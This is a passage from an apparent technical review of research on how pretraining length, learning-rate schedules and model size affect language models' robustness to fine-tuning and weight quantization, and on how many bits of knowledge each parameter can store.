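Every run used the same batch size, 256 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens per step. The 4-billion-token run therefore took about 15,000 steps and the 128-billion-token run about 488,000. These runs don't show whether the model became fragile because it saw more text or because the optimiser took more steps. Using larger batches for the long run, so that it took as many steps as the short one, could separate the two effects.

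Bringing the learning rate to zero gives all the models the same final rate, but they still spend different amounts of time at low rates. On the cosine schedule, the rate is below a tenth of its peak for about the last 18% of training, which is about 2,800 steps in the shortest run and 90,000 in the longest. If long periods at a low learning rate make weights fragile, this design would produce the same pattern.

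Springer and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 at every budget, although the best peak may depend on the budget. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same research group, tuned the peak separately for each combination of model size and budget. Its setup differs, so only the trend can be compared directly. For a 100M model trained with the standard optimiser, AdamW, the best peak fell from 0.04 at 5 tokens per parameter to 0.007 at 160 and above. Springer and colleagues' single peak therefore probably suited some of their models better than others.

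The models are also tiny. Even the largest has less than a tenth of OLMo-1B's parameters, so perplexity has to serve as a proxy for ability. A rise in perplexity on web text can mean that the model has lost knowledge, or that its predictions have shifted towards mathematics problems or Python code whatever the input. Perplexity doesn't distinguish between these changes, though further training or a few examples in the prompt might reverse the second.

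### Tokens or tokens per parameter?

Springer and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning experiments on the 15M and 90M models and plotted the results, but they don't state inflection points for these models or compare the sizes. Such a comparison could help to show whether the inflection point comes at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters or at a fixed number of tokens. With a fixed ratio, the 90M model should reach the inflection point with six times as many tokens as the 15M model, whereas with a fixed number, all three models should reach it at the same budget. Because the budgets double each time, a sixfold difference would be detectable but couldn't be measured precisely. The comparison would also need reliable parameter counts and equally large weight changes at every size, since larger changes make the inflection point come earlier.

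OLMo-1B, a rougher comparison, began to decline at about 2.5 trillion tokens, while some of the 30M models were already declining by 128 billion. Decline therefore can't start at the same token count for both. A ratio of 2,100 tokens per parameter fits better, because it puts the 30M model's inflection point at about 63 billion tokens, within the range of the sweep. It also predicts that the 90M model would not decline by 128 billion tokens. But the two experiments used different pretraining text, fine-tuning data and measures of performance, and the 30M model's inflection point varies with the task.

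The experiments by Li, Gai and colleagues cover a much wider range of sizes and give a less clear answer. They did nearly 600 pretraining runs on models of 30 to 600 million parameters, at 5 to 2,560 tokens per parameter, again with the learning rate falling to zero at the end of each run. They mainly studied the optimiser, the rule that turns the model's errors into weight updates. AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a whole and makes the update equally strong in every direction in which the matrix acts.

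They fine-tuned each model at many learning rates and recorded its loss on the task and on web text, to measure how much it learned and how much it remembered. They then drew a frontier of the best combinations of the two that each model could reach, which avoids having to choose a single learning rate. Muon gave a lower pretraining loss than AdamW at every budget, but beyond a certain budget the AdamW models had the better frontier. The table gives this crossover in tokens per parameter, with the token budget in brackets, for four fine-tuning datasets: Alpaca (instructions), GSM8K, MusicPile (music) and StackMathQA (mathematics questions).

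| Model | Alpaca | GSM8K | MusicPile | StackMathQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30M | 160 (4.8B) | 80 (2.4B) | 640 (19.2B) | 320 (9.6B) |
| 60M | 80 (4.8B) | 80 (4.8B) | 80 (4.8B) | 80 (4.8B) |
| 100M | 80 (8B) | 40 (4B) | 80 (8B) | 40 (4B) |
| 300M | 40 (12B) | 10 (3B) | 40 (12B) | 20 (6B) |
| 600M | 20 (12B) | 5 (3B) | 10 (6B) | 10 (6B) |

As the models grow 20-fold, the crossover ratio falls by a factor of 8 to 64, depending on the dataset. The number of tokens at the crossover changes much less, and on GSM8K it stays between 2.4 and 4.8 billion. The crossover after fine-tuning is therefore closer to a fixed token budget than to a fixed ratio.

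This is only indirect evidence about the inflection point. A crossover is the budget at which one optimiser overtakes the other, and the AdamW model could still be improving at that budget. The crossover also depends on Muon's lead in pretraining loss, which shrinks as models get larger at a fixed ratio. Every model got the same 20 million fine-tuning tokens, so the larger ones got far fewer per parameter.

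Random noise gives a different pattern. When Li, Gai and colleagues added noise equal to 10% of the size of each weight matrix, the AdamW models overtook the Muon models at 40 tokens per parameter for every size from 30M to 300M, and at 20 for 600M. The number of tokens per parameter at the crossover is much more stable than the total token count, which rises from 1.2 to 12 billion. The crossover again comes earlier with larger disturbances. For the 30M model, it falls from 160 tokens per parameter with 5% noise to 20 with 20% noise.

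The noise experiments also show that the ratio can't be the only cause of fragility. In all 36 combinations of size and budget, the AdamW model tolerated more noise than the Muon model before its loss rose by a given amount, typically about 1.4 times as much. The two models in each pair had the same number of parameters and pretraining tokens, so the difference must come from how the optimiser arranged the weights. Saturation could still play a part, because the Muon models predicted text better and may have stored more information in the same number of parameters.

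## Quantizing models trained on different amounts of data

Random noise is a clean test of fragility, but developers never add it on purpose, whereas they do round weights. The effects of rounding are also easier to compare across models than those of fine-tuning, because there is no learning rate to choose and no new task to learn. The damage is the loss after rounding minus the loss before. It takes little computing to measure, so researchers have measured it for well over a thousand models and fitted formulas to the results.

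### What rounding does to the weights

A number stored in b bits can take only 2^b values. In the simple scheme that Kumar and colleagues describe, these values are the whole numbers from −2^(b−1) to 2^(b−1) − 1, multiplied by a step size that maps the largest weight to the largest whole number.

Suppose a model contains the weights 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04. With 4 bits, the whole numbers run from −8 to 7, so the step is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.10. Dividing the weights by the step gives 7, −3.3, 1.2 and 0.4, which round to 7, −3, 1 and 0. The model then computes with 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0. The table shows the same weights at other bit widths.

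| Bits | Step | 0.70 becomes | −0.33 becomes | 0.12 becomes | 0.04 becomes | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0055 | 0.700 | −0.331 | 0.121 | 0.039 | 0.0008 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.70 | −0.23 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.123 |

At 8 bits the weights barely change, while at 2 bits only the largest one survives.

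Engineers call this method round-to-nearest. More sophisticated methods such as GPTQ and AWQ, described in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025), run sample text through the model and look for rounded weights that change each layer's output as little as possible. They also usually give each group of about 128 weights its own step, so that one unusually large weight affects only its own group.

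### Longer pretraining, more damage

Kumar and colleagues pretrained 465 models with 30, 60, 110 or 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, or about 7 to 870 tokens per parameter. Many runs used reduced precision during training, but the basic result comes from those trained at the usual 16 bits. As in Springer and colleagues' small-model experiments, each model came from a complete run, so the learning rate had finished decaying. Kumar and colleagues then quantized the models with GPTQ.

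At every model size, the damage grew with the amount of pretraining data. With the same data, larger models lost less, and each bit removed multiplied the damage. When the smallest model had seen enough text and the rounding was coarse enough, more pretraining made the quantized model worse. The formula they fitted to the damage δ is

δ = C · (D^γD / N^γN) · exp(−P/γ)

where D and N are tokens and parameters as before, P is the number of bits after rounding and C is a constant. The fitted values are γD = 0.507, γN = 0.344 and γ = 0.591. The formula accounts for 97% of the variation in the damage, though only on the points used to fit it.

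It can't be used to calculate the damage itself, because Kumar and colleagues left fitted offsets out of the printed version to keep it readable. But it does show how the damage changes:

- Doubling the tokens multiplies the damage by 2^0.507, or about 1.42.
- Doubling the parameters multiplies it by 2^−0.344, or about 0.79.
- Doubling both multiplies it by about 1.12.
- Removing one bit multiplies it by e^(1/0.591), or about 5.4.

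By this formula, a model pretrained on 28 times as much text needs just one more bit to keep the damage the same.

The same kind of formula fitted the damage from AWQ and round-to-nearest, with somewhat different constants. Kumar and colleagues also repeated the experiment on the 30-million-parameter model with linear instead of cosine learning-rate decay, and the damage still grew with data. This is a weak check, because both schedules lower the learning rate steadily for most of training. The sweep measured only loss, so it doesn't show how many benchmark points a quantized model would lose.

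Kumar and colleagues describe their formula as approximately a power law in D/N. If that were exactly right, γD and γN would be equal, and doubling both the tokens and the parameters would leave the damage unchanged. The formula can be rewritten to show how far it is from this:

D^0.507 / N^0.344 = (D/N)^0.344 · D^0.163

The damage therefore depends on the number of tokens per parameter and, more weakly, on the total number of tokens. At equal tokens per parameter, the formula predicts about 38% more damage for the sweep's 220-million-parameter model than for its 30-million-parameter one. An 8-billion-parameter model at the same ratio would suffer about 1.8 times as much damage as the 220-million-parameter one, if the formula held that far beyond the data.

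### The critical data size

As with random noise, there is a budget beyond which more text does net harm, and here the fitted formulas give an expression for it. Adding δ to the Chinchilla formula gives the loss of the quantized model:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + δ

The first two terms don't depend on D. The loss is lowest where the gain from slightly more text exactly cancels the extra damage, which happens when

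β · B/D^β = γD · δ.

In Kumar and colleagues' fit, β (0.497) and γD (0.507) are nearly equal, so more training text starts to hurt once the damage from rounding is about as large as the data penalty B/D^β. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, that penalty is only 0.06 after 3 trillion tokens. This estimate combines two separate fits, but it suggests that even a little rounding damage could make further pretraining counterproductive for heavily overtrained models.

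Solving the condition for D gives the critical data size, which is the inflection point for quantization:

D_crit = (β · B · N^γN · e^(P/γ) / (γD · C))^(1/(γD + β))

The exponent outside the brackets is 1/1.003, which is so close to 1 that it has almost no effect. Each extra bit therefore multiplies the critical data size by about 5.4, the same factor by which it divides the damage. Going from 3 to 8 bits multiplies the critical data size by 5.4⁵, or about 4,600.

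Suppose a 30-million-parameter model quantized to 3 bits starts getting worse after 10 billion training tokens. At 4 bits this critical size would be 54 billion tokens, and at 8 bits it would be 46 trillion, or about 1.5 million tokens per parameter. That is more than the 36 trillion tokens used to train Qwen3, so 8-bit models are hardly affected in practice. Kumar and colleagues estimate that for models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, the damage starts to matter at around 5 bits and dominates below that.

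The critical data size for quantization also grows with the model, but slowly. Doubling the parameters raises it by about 27%, so the critical number of tokens per parameter falls by more than a third.

### The same test on a family of released models

Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, tested much larger models using published checkpoints from Pythia, a family of models of many sizes trained on the same text. They took 20 checkpoints from each of six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and rounded their weights to 2, 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ. They used checkpoints only up to about 206 billion tokens, where Pythia's training data starts to repeat. By then the largest model had seen only about 17 tokens per parameter and the smallest about 1,300.

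They too found that damage grows with data and shrinks with model size. Their formula is

δ = 0.017 · D^0.525 / (N^0.226 · P^5.50)

They also estimated how many tokens it would take to produce a given amount of damage. Their 4-bit estimates don't quite follow from this formula. The estimates imply exponents of about 0.66 for data and 0.38 for parameters, probably because the much larger damage at 2 bits dominates the joint fit.

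| | Kumar and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues, joint formula | Ouyang and colleagues, 4-bit estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of the data | 0.507 | 0.525 | 0.66 |
| Exponent of the parameters | 0.344 | 0.226 | 0.38 |
| Effect of doubling both | × 1.12 | × 1.23 | × 1.21 |
| Effect of using 3 bits instead of 4 | × 5.4 | × 4.9 | not applicable |
| Effect of using 4 bits instead of 8 | × 870 | × 45 | not applicable |

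Ouyang et al. and Kumar et al. agree that damage from quantization grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. They also agree that the data exponent is larger than the parameter exponent, so damage rises when a model and its training text grow together. They disagree about 8 bits because Ouyang et al. assumed that damage follows a power law in the number of bits, while Kumar et al. assumed an exponential. Ouyang et al. tested nothing above 4 bits, so their formula provides little evidence about 8-bit models.

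Their 4-bit estimates also make it possible to check the role of tokens per parameter directly. They put the damage at 0.2, which means that the model assigns about 18% less probability to the correct token, at the following budgets:

| Model size | Tokens needed | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.4T | 1,440 |
| 7B | 4.5T | 640 |
| 70B | 17.3T | 250 |
| 405B | 48.5T | 120 |

The last column falls twelvefold as the token count rises 34-fold, whereas it would be constant if tokens per parameter determined the damage. All of these token counts are beyond the range of the data, however, and the paper's headline prediction is for models trained on 100 trillion tokens, almost 500 times the largest count in the data.

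The trend was nearly identical on a second test text and with two other quantization methods. The same kind of formula also fitted the Llama and Qwen models. These are checkpoints from single runs, though, so the effects of data and learning-rate decay are mixed together, as in the OLMo-1B experiments. Ouyang and colleagues observed that weights change a lot between early checkpoints and very little between late ones, and argued that rounding pushes late weights outside the range they have recently covered. But a falling learning rate would also make late checkpoints more alike, whatever the amount of text.

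### How the learning rate changes the result

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that the learning rate explains most of the trend. They quantized hundreds of checkpoints from open models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. The developers of one of these models, the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, keeping the learning rate constant for about 10 trillion tokens and lowering it only at the end. The damage from 4-bit quantization rose quickly at the start of training, stayed roughly constant for trillions of tokens, and then rose sharply when the learning rate fell.

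By the end of the constant phase, SmolLM3 had been trained on about 3,300 tokens per parameter, more than OLMo-1B had when it began to decline. If that ratio alone made a model fragile, the damage would have kept growing. Saturation could explain the early rise and the plateau, since a saturated model might stop getting more fragile, but it doesn't easily explain why the damage jumped while the model trained on only the last tenth of its data.

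To test this under controlled conditions, Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model with the same kind of schedule and lowered the learning rate at different points between 10 and 100 billion tokens. After the decay, quantization damaged the models about equally regardless of how many tokens they had been trained on, whereas Kumar and colleagues' formula predicts that ten times more text would multiply the damage by 3.2.

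They then repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment with both schedules. With the cosine schedule, damage grew with data as before. With warmup-stable-decay, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and not at all in a 160-million-parameter one. The learning rate therefore accounts for a large part of the effect, but the slower growth at 70 million parameters suggests that it doesn't account for all of it. The longest run of the 160-million-parameter model reached only 625 tokens per parameter, so the experiment could have missed an effect that appears at higher ratios.

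In runs that differed only in peak learning rate, higher rates also led to less quantization damage. Models trained at 0.001 and 0.003 had similar loss at full precision, but the one trained at 0.003 performed better after rounding. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained OLMo-2-7B on 300 billion tokens at four rates. A developer comparing two such recipes only by full-precision loss could easily pick the one that quantizes worse.

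In one comparison, a cosine schedule with a much higher peak learning rate gave both a lower loss and less damage from 4-bit quantization than warmup-stable-decay. Stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, also reduced the damage, but by less than a higher learning rate did. The damage seems to depend on several training settings that developers can adjust. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues connect these settings through sharpness, which rose whenever the learning rate decayed.

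Skipping learning rate decay wouldn't help much, because the decay lowers the loss at the end of training. One alternative is to keep the learning rate constant and average several recent checkpoints. For the 160-million-parameter model, averaging gave a worse full-precision model than decay did, but a better 3-bit model than any of the runs with decay.

Post-training can also make a model more or less tolerant of rounding. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantized SmolLM3 to 3 bits after each stage of its development. Training on longer texts reduced the damage, and a stage that taught general reasoning skills increased it considerably. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training then reduced it again. The released model blends the preference-trained weights (90%) with those from the reasoning stage (10%), and quantization damaged it less than either of those two models.

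### Rounding during training

Developers can also round weights during training, so that the model learns to work with rounded weights. Kumar and colleagues found that this reduces a model's effective parameter count, meaning that it behaves as if it had fewer parameters. By their formula, this alone should make rounding after training more harmful. But the model also adapts to rounding during training, and this effect was stronger, so models trained at lower precision degraded less when quantized afterwards.

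The same dependence on size and data still appears. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) finds that, at low bit widths, larger models can match full-precision accuracy for more training tokens. Ouyang and colleagues trained models of 120 million and 1.2 billion parameters with weights limited to three values. Both fell behind their 16-bit counterparts during training, the smaller one first.

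Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, offer a theory of why rounding might act like a loss of parameters. They study a much simpler model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. Some patterns in the inputs are strong and others weak, and the strength of the i-th pattern falls as i^(−a), where a is greater than 1. The model's error is then bounded, up to constant factors, by

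σ² + 1/M_eff^(a−1) + 1/n_eff^((a−1)/a) + ε

Here σ² is noise that no model can predict, M_eff is the effective number of parameters, n_eff is the effective number of training examples, and ε is an extra error from rounding. The two middle terms play the same roles as the size and data penalties in the Chinchilla formula.

The effect of quantization depends on the number format. Floating-point formats space their values more closely near zero, so smaller numbers have smaller rounding errors. Integer formats space them evenly, as in the example above, so the error is about the same for large and small numbers. In the theory, both formats reduce the effective amount of data and add the extra error. Only integer-like rounding also reduces the effective number of parameters, because its constant error hides the weakest patterns, and the parameters that would have learned those patterns become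 useless.

This supports Kumar and colleagues' idea of an effective parameter count, which they derived from integer rounding. Simulations on artificial data matched the predicted exponents closely, for example −0.34 against a predicted −1/3. But Zhang and colleagues could establish the reduction in effective parameters only in their upper bound on the error, not in their lower bound. The theory also covers only rounding during training, so it does not explain why rounding a finished model does more damage after longer pretraining.

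### Current small models at 4 bits

The fitted formulas come from models whose largest training set was 206 billion tokens, while developers now train small models on trillions. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, tested several current model families on 11 benchmarks. They report the share of the original model's above-chance score that the quantized model keeps. If random guessing scores 25%, the original model 65% and the quantized model 55%, the quantized model has kept 30 of the original's 40 points above chance, or 75%.

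For the Qwen3 family, quantized with GPTQ, the percentages are:

| Bits | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.7 | 100.8 | 100.1 | 100.2 | 100.1 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 80.7 | 95.4 | 95.9 | 98.1 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 44.2 | 72.4 | 81.2 | 87.9 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

No model lost any ability at 8 bits, as Kumar and colleagues' critical data size would suggest. At 4 bits, models with 4 billion parameters or more kept at least 95% of their ability, while the smallest lost nearly 30%. People who quantize a model to fit it on a phone often use the sizes that lose the most. At 3 bits, scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning fell much further than scores on tests of common sense.

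As with the Llama 2 family, size and tokens per parameter vary together in the table, so their effects can't be separated. If all five sizes were trained on the 36 trillion tokens reported for the 8-billion-parameter model, the smallest had 60,000 tokens per parameter and the largest about 2,600.

Zhou and colleagues' results also allow a comparison of models that are similar in size but were pretrained on very different amounts of data. The columns give the percentage of ability kept. SPQR is a method that stores the most sensitive weights at higher precision.

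| Model | Tokens per parameter | GPTQ, 4 bits | GPTQ, 3 bits | AWQ, 3 bits | SPQR, 3 bits | Round-to-nearest, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 286 | 94.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 | 89.2 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,875 | 93.6 | 67.5 | 73.4 | 88.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | about 4,400 | 97.4 | 83.3 | 82.7 | 91.2 | 37.9 |

The models with more tokens per parameter lost more with round-to-nearest. Qwen3-8B was the most robust of the three with every other method, despite having the most pretraining. Llama-3-8B lost clearly more than Llama-2-7B with GPTQ at 3 bits, but not with AWQ or SPQR. Small differences mean little here, since Zhou and colleagues report 97.4% for Qwen3-8B with GPTQ at 4 bits in this comparison and 95.9% in another. The three models also differ in data, architecture and training recipe, any of which could hide an effect of tokens per parameter. Still, tokens per parameter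 poorly predicts how well models of this size quantize with modern methods.

Two other 2026 papers also found that smaller models are more sensitive to quantization. In *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026), 4-bit AWQ raised the perplexity of Pythia-70M by 10.2% to 14.6%, depending on the optimiser used in pretraining, but that of a larger model by only 3.4% to 4.5%. The models trained with Muon-based optimisers had the lowest perplexity after quantization. That need not contradict Li, Gai and colleagues' finding that Muon models tolerate less noise, because a model's perplexity can rise more and still end up lower if it started lower. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (2026) limited weights to three values in models of 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, and the smaller models were again more sensitive.

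There is less evidence on models that are fine-tuned and then quantized. *Adapting Methods for Domain-Specific Japanese Small LMs* (2026) reports that two fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models based on Llama 3 did slightly better at 4 bits, while a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B did much worse. The paper's proposed explanation is that Qwen's attention layers share some weights between several components, so one rounding error affects all of them. But Llama 3 shares weights in the same way, and in Zhou and colleagues' tests the original Qwen2.5-7B kept 87% to 97% of its ability at 4 bits. The drop may be specific to that fine-tuned model or to the narrow technical questions used to test it.

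Large models lose very little at 4 bits, much less than the earlier formulas predict. Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, rounded Qwen3-32B to a 4-bit floating-point format without using any sample text. Its accuracy fell by an average of 0.43 percentage points across six benchmarks, and its loss rose by 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the text. Interpolating between Ouyang and colleagues' 4-bit estimates for 7 and 70 billion parameters gives a rise of about 0.4 for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens. The gap is at least tenfold, but some of it may come from the different number format and training recipe.

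Chen and colleagues also found that pretraining gives models some of their resistance to rounding. They compared the pretrained model with an untrained copy with random weights. Rounding changed the weights of both by almost the same proportion, but by the last layer the error in the model's internal values was 5.5 times larger in the random copy. In the pretrained model, each layer tends to add error in the opposite direction to the error it receives, so the two partly cancel. Removing this cancellation from the middle layers nearly tripled the final error relative to the size of the internal values.

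This is consistent with the finding that damage grows with pretraining. An untrained model predicts text no better than chance, so even large internal errors can't make it much worse, whereas a well-trained model's predictions can degrade a lot. Chen and colleagues compared only the beginning and end of pretraining, so their results don't show whether the cancellation keeps getting stronger throughout or weakens late in a long run, when Kumar and colleagues would expect the model to become more fragile.

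## Measuring how many bits a parameter can store

Saturation could explain some of the results so far, such as the long plateau in SmolLM3's rounding damage. Testing that requires knowing how much information a model holds and the most it could hold. Several groups have measured the maximum by training models on data whose information content they could calculate exactly.

### Counting knowledge in bits

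One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Finding one of 8 equally likely possibilities takes three such questions, or log2 8 = 3 bits, and finding one of K takes log2 K bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented people and gave each a random birth date from a range of 200 years, with 12 months of 28 days. That makes 67,200 possible dates, so storing one person's date takes log2 67,200, or about 16 bits.

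A model can also store part of the information about a date. If it gives the correct date a probability of 1/100, that is the same as guessing at random among 100 dates, so it has stored log2(67,200 ÷ 100), or about 9.4 of the 16 bits. Researchers can calculate the 100 by raising e to the model's loss on the date.

### About 2 bits per parameter from invented biographies

Each invented person had six independent attributes:

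| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.59 |

The biographies also named the city where the person worked, but this added no information because it followed from the employer. A model can't infer the other facts from one another, so if it gets them right, it must have stored them. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) lists this among several advantages of such data, but mainly emphasizes that small models trained on it store and use knowledge much as large ones do.

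Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the stored information per parameter as

R = M · [log2(M₀/e^p₁) + log2(S₀/e^p₂)] / N

Here M is the number of people, M₀ the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes and N the number of parameters. The loss on names is p₁, and the total loss over all attributes is p₂. Ordinary words such as "was born on" don't count, because they carry no facts.

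Suppose a model has learned one million people perfectly. It still can't predict whose biography comes next, so its loss on names is the logarithm of one million, and the first term is log2(160 million ÷ 1 million), or 7.3 bits. Its loss on attributes is zero, so the second term is 47.6 bits. Together that is 54.9 bits per person, or about 55 million bits for all one million people. A model with 27.5 million parameters would need to store an average of 2 bits per parameter.

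Allen-Zhu and Li proved that the formula gives a lower bound. Apart from small terms, no model can reach those losses with fewer bits in its weights, however it stores them. The proof applies to the average over many random datasets, because a designer could build the answers to any one dataset into the program itself.

"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" describes training models of 1 million to 500 million parameters, based on OpenAI's GPT-2 design, on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. When training presented each fact 1,000 times, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. Models learned almost everything whenever the data required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. The Llama and Mistral designs gave about the same figure, as did a version of GPT-2 without feed-forward layers.

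With only 100 presentations of each fact, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter, so the practical limit depends on how often facts recur in the training text as well as on the model. Most of the experiments reworded the facts at each presentation, which worked slightly better than repeating fixed sentences.

Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, even in models at the peak of 2 bits per parameter, while rounding them to 4 bits lowered the peak to 0.7 bits per parameter. An 8-bit weight can hold at most 8 bits, so models at the 2-bit peak were using about a quarter of the physical limit.

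Low-quality data had a larger effect than any change of design. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk, made up of biographies of 100 million other people, so many that each appeared less than once on average. With 100 presentations of the useful facts, the model stored 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without junk. With 300, 600 and 1,000 presentations, it stored 3, 1.5 and 1.3 times less. The junk slowed the learning of the useful facts rather than filling the weights, since the model learned almost nothing from it.

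Junk text that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did no harm. Putting a special marker in front of useful text, much as a web address might identify a reliable site, cut the loss from 20-fold to twofold. Web text contains many facts that appear only a few times, so a model could read trillions of tokens and still store far less than 2 bits of useful facts per parameter.

### About 3.6 bits per parameter from random strings

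In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) replaced language with strings of 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possible tokens. Each token contains 11 bits of information, so each string contains 704. The strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them.

A model's loss on a text, converted to bits, is the length to which the model could compress that text. Subtracting this length from the true information content gives the amount stored:

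stored bits = 704 × number of strings − total loss on the strings in bits

Morris and colleagues trained each model on datasets of increasing size. Models memorized small datasets completely, but beyond a certain size the amount they stored stopped rising. That plateau is the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters, trained at 16-bit precision, levelled off at about 25 million bits, or about 35,700 strings. Across 16 model designs, the average was 3.51 bits per parameter, ranging from 2.86 to 3.94. Training at 32-bit precision raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the extra bits in each parameter stored no training data.

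This procedure is the clearest available test of saturation. A model is saturated with a kind of data if more of that data no longer increases the number of bits it stores. The test works only if the model trains for long enough. On the largest dataset, 8 million strings, one model's total was still about 45% below its plateau after a million steps, when it had seen each string only about 256 times. Morris and colleagues expected the total to rise with longer training. A low total from a single run can therefore mean that training was too short, and only a plateau across many dataset sizes shows the limit.

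Real text is harder to analyse, because a model can predict a passage well without having been trained on it. If a model correctly computes 2 to the power of 100, it may have memorized the answer or learned to multiply. Morris and colleagues separated memorization from generalization with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. For each passage, they measured how many bits the reference model needs to encode it, and how many bits are needed using either the reference model or the trained model, whichever predicts the passage better. The difference is the information the trained model stores about that specific passage, which they call unintended memorization. They count the rest of the trained model's information about the passage as generalization.

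On web text with duplicates removed, this memorization rose with dataset size until the data exceeded the model's capacity, and then fell. Loss on new text rose as the dataset approached capacity and fell rapidly once the dataset exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model unable to store each passage separately has to reuse the same information for many passages, and that this reuse produces generalization.

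Such reuse would let a full model keep improving. Long-trained models should retain very little about the average document. The formula that Morris and colleagues fitted predicts that, above about 100 tokens per parameter, nobody could tell from a model's loss whether a given passage was in its training data. But their measurements on text track only the memorized details and don't show whether the total information in the weights stays at the limit after that point.

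### Why the two figures differ

The two studies trained models to store different things. A model trained on biographies also has to learn English sentences and connect each fact to a name, so that it can retrieve the fact from a differently worded prompt. Allen-Zhu and Li don't count the capacity used for this, whereas a measurement with random strings counts everything the model stores.

The 6.86-million-parameter model had also seen each of its strings tens of thousands of times by the time it reached its plateau, compared with 1,000 times for each biography. Allen-Zhu and Li excluded the embeddings of tokens that never appear in their data, which reduced GPT-2 small's parameter count from 124 million to 88 million. Counting all the parameters would lower their estimate of bits per parameter.

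Morris and colleagues describe the 2-bit figure as an estimate made through quantization, but it came from the losses of unquantized models. Both figures come from particular training runs, and a better-trained model might store more. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the Morris method to another family of small Transformers (the architecture behind nearly all language models) and got 0.78 bits per parameter. No study has varied the data, the number of presentations and the model design separately to see which matters most.

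### The smallest model that can hold a set of facts

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, chose a set of facts and looked for the smallest model that could learn all of them. Each fact had three parts, as in "Paris, capital of, France", but the last part was chosen at random. Every entity had its own token, so the model did not have to parse sentences.

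Each model was trained on the full dataset at every step for up to 40,000 steps, so each example was presented up to 40 times as often as in the main biography experiments. An automatic search looked for good training settings, and a run counted as successful only if the model reached 100% accuracy and kept it for 50 steps.

The width a one-layer model needed grew only logarithmically with the number of facts, and a model 19 units wide memorized 49,920 facts. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the larger datasets needed much larger models. They conclude that earlier studies, which trained and tuned their models less, underestimated how well capacity scales.

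But this logarithmic law leaves out the embedding table, which has a row of numbers for each entity and so grows with the dataset. In the largest experiment, the rest of the model had 4,617 parameters. The facts contain 49,920 × log2 16,640, or about 700,000 bits, which would be 152 bits for each of those parameters. A 16-bit or 32-bit number can't hold that much, so most of the information must be in the embeddings, which made up 99% of the model. With every parameter counted, the six largest datasets gave between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, and the figure appeared to be levelling off.

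Another experiment kept the number of facts at 9,216 but used a smaller vocabulary. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the model needed a width of 45, and about three-quarters of its parameters were outside the embeddings. The same arithmetic gives about 1.8 bits per parameter, so the result of roughly 2 doesn't depend on a huge embedding table.

The largest model in these experiments has about 320,000 parameters, and nothing shows that the pattern continues to a billion. The facts are also random. When the data had regularities, such as each sibling pair appearing in both directions, smaller models were enough. Real knowledge has many such regularities, so counting the facts in a text overstates the storage they need.

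### Counting the facts that real models know

Companies that sell access to closed models rarely publish the models' sizes. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to infer a model's size from how many obscure facts it can recall. Li reasons that a model can't deduce the founding year of a little-known museum, so it needs parameters to store the year.

Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty, drawing the harder ones from the database Wikidata and from records of computer science researchers. A model's score is the average share of correct answers across the levels, with no penalty for wrong ones. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the score rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Li then used this relationship to estimate the size of a closed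 model from its score.

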